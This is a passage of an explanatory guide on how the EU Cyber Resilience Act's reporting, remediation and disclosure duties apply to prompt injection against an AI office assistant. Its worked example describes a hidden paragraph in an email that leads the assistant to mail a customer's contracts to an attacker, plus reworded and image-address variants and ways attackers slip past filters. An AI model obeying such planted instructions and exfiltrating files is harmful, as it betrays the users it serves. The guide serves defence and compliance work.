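The assistant may also have had a safeguard before the attack, such as a setting, off by default, that asks before sending mail. On a literal reading, the measure was already available, so the 14 days might be over before A knows of any exploitation. It makes more sense to start the period when A tells customers that the setting stops this attack, since until then they had no particular reason to use it.

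If no corrective or mitigating measure is available, the 14-day period for the final report does not begin, and the Act sets no other deadline for it. The CSIRT can still request intermediate reports, and the Commission, in its draft, expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more. This should be rare for agents, because a manufacturer can nearly always remove a tool or advise customers to turn a function off. A might have an understandable business reason for leaving mail access on, since an office assistant is much less useful without it, but that does not show that no mitigating measure exists. A would have to explain to an authority why it chose to leave its customers exposed.

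ENISA's platform has no counter for the final report's 14-day deadline, so A has to track it. The report must state when the measure became available, so an authority can use A's own entry to check whether A met the deadline.

### A second attack in different words

Counting vulnerabilities by route means that the existing notification also covers a reworded email that again makes the assistant send files without approval. If every wording counted as a new vulnerability, one campaign could oblige A to enter hundreds of notifications in the web form, because attackers can reword an injection endlessly.

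If A has not yet filed the final report on the first attack, it reports the second by updating the open notification, and the platform alerts the CSIRT, ENISA and any other CSIRTs that have received the notification. If the second attack is much more damaging than the first, this update may be the most useful information A sends.

After the final report, the entry is locked. If the second email succeeds because a customer has not installed the update, A has no new duty, since the authorities already know the vulnerability and its remedy. If it succeeds against an updated assistant because of a flaw in the new confirmation step, such as a way to send mail without triggering it, that flaw is a new vulnerability and needs a new notification. The case is less clear if the email succeeds because a filter misses new wording. Arguably, the old vulnerability never went away and A has already notified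 it. But without a new notification, the authorities would have a closed file describing a safeguard that attackers have since defeated. A should file again and refer to the first notification, since at worst the CSIRT will close the second one as a duplicate.

The same flaw may also affect several of A's products, such as a desktop assistant and a browser extension that use the same server. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* describes the practice as one notification per event, even when several of a company's product lines are affected.

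Severe incidents work differently because each one is a separate event. If an intruder publishes a tampered version of the assistant in March and another in May, A has to notify twice, even if the intruder used the same stolen password both times.

### From complaint to final report

Suppose a customer complains on Monday 9 November 2026, and A treats the case as an exploited vulnerability. The times are in UTC, as in ENISA's examples.

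| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 Nov, 09:10 | The customer writes that the assistant "did something odd" and that the sent folder contains an email nobody wrote | A begins its initial assessment |
| 09:40 | Support passes the complaint to the security team, which opens a log | Not yet aware |
| 11:30 | The customer's records show that the assistant sent three contracts to an unknown address during a request for a summary | Debatable, as the cause is unknown |
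| 14:20 | A finds an email in the same session with a hidden paragraph that names the address | A is aware; the early warning is due on Tuesday at 14:20 and the notification on Thursday at 14:20 |
| 18:00 | A sends all customers instructions for switching off the assistant's access to mail | The 14 days probably begin |
| 20:00 | A files the early warning | Over 18 hours to spare |
| Tue 10 Nov | In 50 test runs the assistant sends the files 11 times, and never once A has removed the hidden paragraph | Stronger evidence, no change to the deadlines |
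| Wed 11 Nov, 10:00 | A second customer reports the same kind of theft through a differently worded email | Same vulnerability, so A adds it to the open notification |
| Thu 12 Nov, 11:00 | A files the 72-hour notification | Over three hours to spare |
| Fri 13 Nov, 09:00 | A releases an update that asks for approval before mail goes to a new recipient | The 14 days begin now if advice to users does not count |
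| Fri 20 Nov | A files the final report, giving the dates of both measures | In time on either reading, which would allow until 23 or 27 November |
| Tue 1 Dec, 10:00 | A confirms that another attacker has used an image address to take data from a customer | New vulnerability; its early warning is due on Wednesday at 10:00 |

The early warning would also have been on time if an authority had dated A's awareness to 11:30 on Monday, or even to the arrival of the complaint. Counted from 11:30 on Monday, the notification was due at 11:30 on Thursday, and A filed it half an hour before that deadline. Counted from the complaint, it would have been almost two hours late. A could have avoided this risk by filing on Wednesday, when it already had the test results and the second customer's report.

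The customer may have a separate deadline under the GDPR. If the contracts contained personal data, the customer probably became aware of a breach at 11:30 on Monday, almost three hours before A's reporting period under the Act began. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* makes clear that A's filing does not replace the customer's own report.

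## Handling and disclosing a weakness that has no patch

Company A's new confirmation step stops the assistant from emailing files to strangers without the user's approval, but company B's model still follows planted instructions as often as before. Company A therefore has to work out what else the Act requires, and what to tell customers and the public about a weakness that will remain after it files its final report.

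### How far defences can go

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. Developers can mark the untrusted parts of a model's input or train the model to favour some parts over others, but these methods only add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that lacks one.

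David C describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

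Model makers have reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote about its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams on the web.

Test results depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When the researchers used automated search and human testers to revise the attack text after each failure, they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Newer models may resist better, but a low rate against a fixed list of attacks is still weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

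Before relying on a rate that B publishes, A should find out whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts the attacker had, which tools the agent could use, and what counted as success.

Even a reliable low rate leaves many victims if attempts are cheap. The table assumes that attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success | Expected victims if 10,000 customers each receive one email |
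|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 1 |

If the model becomes ten times more resistant, an attacker must send ten times as many emails to get the same number of victims, which costs very little. The improvement is still worth making because a campaign of fixed size would have only a tenth as many victims.

A also cannot easily confirm such low rates by testing. If A sends its assistant 300 planted emails and none succeeds, the true rate could still be 1%, because an attack with a 1% chance fails 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. The test also covers only the wordings A thought of.

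### What "remediate" can mean

From December 2027, Part II of Annex I will govern how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities during a product's support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Manufacturers' central duty will be to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", "including by providing security updates", in relation to the risks those vulnerabilities pose.

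A strict reader could argue that remediating a vulnerability means removing it. Another point in the same part requires update mechanisms to ensure that vulnerabilities are "fixed or mitigated", while the duty to remediate does not mention mitigation. But the same phrase also supports the opposite conclusion, because requiring a mechanism to deliver mitigations would make little sense if mitigation never satisfied the Act.

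According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, manufacturers need not patch every vulnerability, and the right remedy depends on the risk. For example, a smart home hub that lets remote attackers run code may need an immediate patch, because they could take over other devices. If exploiting a printer's flaw requires dismantling the machine and soldering parts to its motherboard, documenting the flaw and advising users may be enough.

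The email attack is much more like the hub case, since anyone can carry it out remotely with one message. A could not address it by adding a paragraph to the manual, but would not have to make B's model immune. A remediates the email route if strangers can no longer use it to extract files, and A keeps reducing the risk from the model's remaining susceptibility.

The Act does not specify how many days "without delay" allows. For an agent, it makes sense to act in stages. A can usually switch off a dangerous function, or tell customers how to do so, within hours. It may need days to add a confirmation step and months to redesign the assistant. An authority would have little reason to object to a redesign taking months if the first measure already protected customers, but A could hardly defend leaving mail access open while it worked on a better solution.

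Annex I also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. This is awkward if the improvement is a new version of B's model, which will probably also write differently and handle new tasks. The European Commission's FAQs allow a combined update where the two are inseparable, and give the example of a PDF reader whose safer file parser rejects some files that the old one accepted. A new model fits that example fairly well. But a confirmation step can be separated from new features, so A should release it without waiting for the next major version.

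Security updates must be free of charge, unless the manufacturer and a business user agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A therefore cannot offer the confirmation step only to customers on its premium plan.

Article 13(21) requires a manufacturer to withdraw or recall a non-conforming product that cannot be corrected. The European Commission regards this as exceptional and mentions hardware in particular. The maker of an agent can nearly always disable the dangerous tool instead. But if the product does nothing without that tool, as with an agent that only pays invoices, disabling it has much the same effect as withdrawing the product.

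### What each defence guarantees and costs

A has six main ways to respond, and they differ most in whether a model or ordinary code does the enforcing.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Nothing; attacks succeed less often | Depends on B, and A must test the whole assistant again |
| Filtering the input | Nothing; known attacks mostly fail | Delay, computing costs and harmless mail blocked by mistake |
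| Narrower permissions | The assistant cannot take an action that the program does not allow | Some tasks no longer work without the user |
| Human confirmation | No action without a person's approval | Interruptions, and approvals given without reading |
| Separating trusted from untrusted data | Untrusted text cannot choose the action | A redesign, and some lost tasks |
| Removing the feature | This route is closed | The feature |

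Retraining is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the model's susceptibility, and it benefits every product built on the model. A cannot retrain a model that B runs, so it can only ask B for improvements or pay for some fine-tuning.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes a dilemma with filters. If the filter is a smaller model than the one it protects, an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that only the main model can decode. If it is equally powerful, every request takes longer and costs more. Red Hat compares filters to the firewalls that protect badly written web applications, which are a useful safety net but no substitute for a secure application. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases.

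David C recommends concentrating on safeguards that do not depend on a model. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an assistant that has just processed a stranger's email should not be able to open the customer's documents folder, because the stranger has no access to it.

The rule only works if A's program keeps the permissions low until the email and any text the assistant kept from it are gone. The email stays in the model's input after the assistant has summarised it, and its content may also survive in a summary or in notes that the assistant keeps for later sessions. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, David C highlights one proposal whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A user who asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email with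 the latest contract attached would have to attach it by hand.

Confirmation preserves more of the assistant's usefulness, but A's program should fill in the confirmation box from the actual tool call, with the real recipient and file names. If the model writes the description, the attacker's text can influence what the user reads before approving. A can also reduce the number of requests by asking only about new recipients and private files.

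Separation is the most ambitious approach. David C cites CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on it. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block actions such as sending a contract to an address taken from a stranger's email. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

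Even with this design, the second model may extract a false bank account number from a stranger's email, and the user may then pay the wrong person. To guard against this, A needs another measure, such as comparing account numbers with earlier invoices.

For the email attack, requiring confirmation now and narrowing permissions in the next version would probably satisfy Annex I. Filters and a better model are worth adding, but A should not rely on them alone when a customer's private files are at risk. A should also watch for tool calls that its program refuses. According to David C, attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so refused calls can reveal one early.

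### Agreeing on disclosure when no patch is coming

Ruohonen and Timmers distinguish three ways of disclosing a vulnerability. The finder can negotiate privately with the supplier, publish everything at once, or go through an intermediary that helps both sides. They call the third coordinated disclosure, though many people also use that term when finder and supplier coordinate directly. Usually, the finder stays silent for a fixed period, called an embargo, while the supplier develops a patch. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, has long given suppliers 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center in the US has long given them 45.

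The reason for an embargo is that users are safer if a vulnerability stays private until a patch is ready. No patch is coming for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, so a finder who waits 90 days for one only keeps customers uninformed. The finder and the manufacturer therefore need to choose a different event to end the embargo.

They should first agree on what counts as resolved. A good criterion is that no text in an incoming email can make the assistant send a file to a new recipient without approval. The researcher can test this by trying to get the assistant to send a file without triggering the confirmation box, and a single success shows that A has not met it. Requiring only that the assistant ignore the researcher's email is too weak, because A can meet that criterion by blocking a few words, and the next email will get through. If A can offer only a statistical improvement,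 they should write down the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the highest acceptable success rate.

For such a check, A needs more than the planted text. The finder's report should also give the assistant's version, the model, the settings, the connected tools, and how many times the finder tried the attack and how often it worked. Without these counts, A may try the email five times, see nothing happen and close the report.

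The publication date should depend on when customers can protect themselves. If they can switch off mail access today, A can publish that advice within days and the details later. If only A can protect them, the finder has good reason to wait until A releases the confirmation step, with a fixed final date in case A does not deliver. If A asks for more time because B is preparing a better model, the finder should agree only if the delay protects someone, which is doubtful if A's safeguard is ready.

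What they publish should let customers decide what to do without handing attackers a finished tool. Customers need to know:

- which function is affected, in which versions and with which model
- the conditions, for example that the assistant can access both mail and documents
- which settings stop the attack
- what can still go wrong after the update, such as false information in a summary

The working text can stay private, along with any trick that got it past a filter. Withholding it has limited value, because a capable attacker who knows the route can write a new text. It still helps, because many attackers are less capable and a tested, reliable text would save them the effort. Defenders need such texts to test their own products, so the finder can share them privately with A, B and a CSIRT.

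The two sides should also agree to reassess the weakness when the model changes. A new version of B's model may resist the old email but follow a different one, or handle tools in a way that weakens A's safeguard. A can keep the finder's texts as a test set and run them after every model change. The advisory should give its date and the model's version so that readers can tell when its figures may be out of date. If A puts security guarantees into its contract with B, as the European Commission's draft guidance suggests, it should also ask for advance notice of model changes.

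### The disclosure policy and the standards behind it

Annex I will require every manufacturer to have a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. Article 13(17) adds a single point of contact for users, which must not limit them to automated tools. A manufacturer could let its own assistant sort incoming reports, but users must also be able to reach a person. This rule is sensible for prompt injection because a report about it usually contains an injection, which could manipulate the assistant.

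The Act does not prescribe the content of the policy. The US agencies CISA and NSA, with partners in Japan and the Netherlands, have published more detailed advice. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, a policy should state the embargo period, the minimum content of a report and how the company will credit finders. It should promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, and should avoid blanket secrecy agreements. The agencies also recommend publishing advisories in a machine-readable format, on a page without a login.

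The promise to researchers matters because their legal position differs between EU countries. Recital 75 of the Act encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them, but it does not itself protect them. Someone who wants to test A's assistant should use their own account and mailbox, whatever A promises.

Two international standards describe the work behind such a policy. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers how a company receives vulnerability reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers the internal work, from checking a report to developing the remedy. Both editions predate the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, so a manufacturer has to add its own rules on success rates and model changes.

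The EU is preparing its own standard on vulnerability handling. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a draft amendment in July 2026 extended the European standards bodies' deadline by two months, to 31 October 2026. A manufacturer who follows the finished standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only once the Official Journal has cited it. According to the European Commission's FAQs, manufacturers must still check whether a standard covers all the risks of their product. A general standard may well not cover language models, so A should not expect it to settle what counts as a remedy for prompt injection.

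### What A must publish, and when

Once a security update is available, Annex I requires the manufacturer to publish information about the vulnerabilities it has fixed. This includes a description of the vulnerabilities, the affected product, their impact and severity, and information to help users remedy them. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication until users have had the chance to install the update.

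It is not obvious whether a confirmation step counts as a fix if the model remains susceptible. The most workable answer is to count each route as a separate vulnerability. The update has closed the email route, so A must publish that vulnerability. It has not fixed the model's general susceptibility, so A has no duty to publish anything about it, though the advisory should mention what remains possible so that it does not mislead.

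A might also make the change on its own server, where customers have nothing to install. That server is part of the product, so the change is probably a security update too, and A should publish it. A has no reason to delay publication for customers' sake, because the change protects them all at once.

From December 2027, when the publication duty in Annex I begins to apply, the Act will cover silent patching, where a supplier corrects a flaw without telling anyone. Ruohonen and Timmers conclude that the Act does not cover it, which is true of the duty to notify authorities because that duty applies only to exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The publication duty matters for agents because their makers can change instructions, filters and models on a server every day without customers noticing.

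### Telling users

The duty to inform users is already binding because it is in Article 14. After becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, a manufacturer must inform the "impacted users" and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also tell them what they can do to reduce the impact. The duty applies whether or not a patch exists, and it has no fixed deadline.

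"Impacted users" could mean customers whose files the attacker took, or everyone whose assistant has the weakness. After an injection, A often cannot tell the two groups apart, because the records that would show an attack are on customers' own computers. When it cannot, it should inform all users. Informing everyone also serves the purpose of the notice, since customers who have not yet been attacked benefit most from learning how to switch off mail access.

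Reporting to the authorities does not excuse A from informing users. A finder and a manufacturer can agree to keep an unexploited weakness confidential, but once A has reliable evidence of an attack, it must notify the authorities and inform users despite any such agreement. It can still leave out the planted text.

If A sends the notice only by email, the affected assistant may summarise it, and an attacker can send a similar email that tells users to "secure" their files by forwarding them. A message inside the program is harder to fake. If a business manages the assistant for its staff, A should also contact the administrator, who can change the setting for everyone. The Act calls for a machine-readable notice where appropriate, which would suit customers who manage many programs at once.

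If the manufacturer does not inform users in good time, the CSIRTs that received the notification may inform them if this is proportionate and necessary. The manufacturer would then lose control over the wording and timing.

### CSIRTs as coordinators and voluntary reports

A finder who gets no answer from A can turn to a national CSIRT. Ruohonen and Timmers summarise a coordinating CSIRT's three main tasks under the NIS 2 Directive as contacting everyone concerned, helping people who report vulnerabilities, and negotiating timelines when a vulnerability affects several parties.

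The last task is especially useful for prompt injection. Suppose a researcher finds an injected text that works against five assistants from different makers, all built on B's model. Each maker may consider it B's problem, while B may say the makers gave their assistants too many permissions. If one maker publishes early, the other four are exposed. A CSIRT can agree a common date with all of them and make sure that each maker protects its own product in the meantime.

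Article 15 also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability in a product, a threat to it, an incident or a near miss to a CSIRT or ENISA. Both bodies must keep the information confidential. A voluntary report creates no new duties for the reporter. The CSIRT may deal with mandatory notifications first.

B's model is only a remote service, so its susceptibility is not a vulnerability of a product. But a new technique that works against it is arguably a "cyber threat" that could change the risk profile of the products built on the model. The researcher in the example could report the technique as a threat without first proving that each assistant is vulnerable.

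The researcher should send the report to the national CSIRT rather than through the reporting platform, because ENISA warns that the platform may mark submissions from non-manufacturers as invalid.

A voluntary report can trigger a manufacturer's deadlines. If a researcher tells a CSIRT that criminals are already using an injection against A's assistant, the CSIRT must inform A without undue delay, and A must then begin its assessment at once.

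### When a CSIRT may delay sharing a notification

Most software is available throughout the EU, so once the CSIRT that first receives a notification passes it on, details of an unfixed weakness can quickly reach more than 20 authorities. Article 16(2) allows that CSIRT to delay passing the notification on in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer requests it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), in force since May 2026, sets the conditions. The security risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and handling restrictions must be insufficient to control it. An example of such a restriction is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. In addition, at least one of these conditions must apply:

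| Condition | When the CSIRT must share in full | The email attack |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects an effective measure within 72 hours | When the 72 hours pass without one | Fits if the confirmation step is nearly ready |
| The notification contains enough to build an attack, particularly one that unskilled attackers could carry out | Once an effective measure is available | Fits if A included the planted text |
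| The CSIRT can share enough for the others to protect their countries | Once an effective measure is available | Fits well: the function and the setting are enough |
| The CSIRT learned of the vulnerability as intermediary in a coordinated disclosure | Once a delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent | Fits if a researcher had already involved the CSIRT |

The second condition fits prompt injection especially well. Turning a general description of most software flaws into a working attack takes a lot of further work, but a prompt injection is a paragraph of ordinary language that someone with no technical skill can paste into an email.

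The delay will usually be short, because the European Commission counts user guidance as an effective measure. Once A has told customers how to switch off mail access, the second and third conditions no longer justify withholding anything. A CSIRT could argue that guidance that few customers follow is not "effective", but the regulation contains no measure of how many do.

A cannot insist on a delay, because the regulation allows the CSIRT to wait but does not require it to. The CSIRT may also withhold a notification from a particular counterpart if that counterpart's ability to keep it confidential is in doubt, or stop sharing through the platform after a security incident there. A's own deadlines stay the same in all these cases.

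A separate and stricter rule covers ENISA. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) says the regulation allows CSIRTs to delay sharing with ENISA too, but the regulation's recitals exclude this. ENISA receives only part of the notification if the manufacturer marks one of three particularly exceptional circumstances in its 72-hour notification: exploitation in only one member state as far as anyone knows, a conflict with that state's essential interests, or an imminent high risk from further sharing.

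Ruohonen and Timmers find these three circumstances so loose that most cases could qualify, and the delegated regulation does not tighten them. A manufacturer that has seen one injection attack on one customer could truthfully claim the first circumstance, even though the same email would work in every country. That would be a poor reason for secrecy, because other CSIRTs could use the warning before the attack arrives. If ENISA sees a systemic risk, it can recommend that the CSIRT share the full notification.

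### Whether the reports create a target

Critics object that the reporting duty gathers Europe's most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in one place. cyberresilienceact.eu calls this an "extraordinary target" and warns that a leak would give attackers a list of weaknesses to exploit. Manufacturers often have to report before a patch exists, and each additional authority that receives a notification is another place it can leak from.

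For mandatory notifications, the objection is weaker than it seems, because a manufacturer reports a vulnerability only when someone is already exploiting it, so at least one attacker already knows about it. The early warning also requires very little technical detail. For vulnerabilities with no corrective or mitigating measure, Article 16(5) requires procedures that limit sharing to those who need to know. These rules reduce the damage from a leak but cannot rule one out.

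Attackers would learn less from a leaked entry about A's assistant than from one about an ordinary flaw, because the general method of prompt injection is public and anyone can try it. But the entry could stay useful to them for longer. An ordinary entry becomes much less useful once customers install the patch, whereas a text that reliably steers B's model may work against many other products until B changes the model. That is a further reason for A to leave the text out of its notification.

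The objection is strongest for voluntary reports of weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, because such a report records something attackers may not know. If A finds an injection route in its own tests and can close it within a week, it gains little by reporting it first. If the same technique threatens other manufacturers' products, or A needs help reaching those manufacturers, the benefit of telling a CSIRT probably outweighs the risk. A can send the working injection text separately, once the CSIRT has agreed how to protect it.
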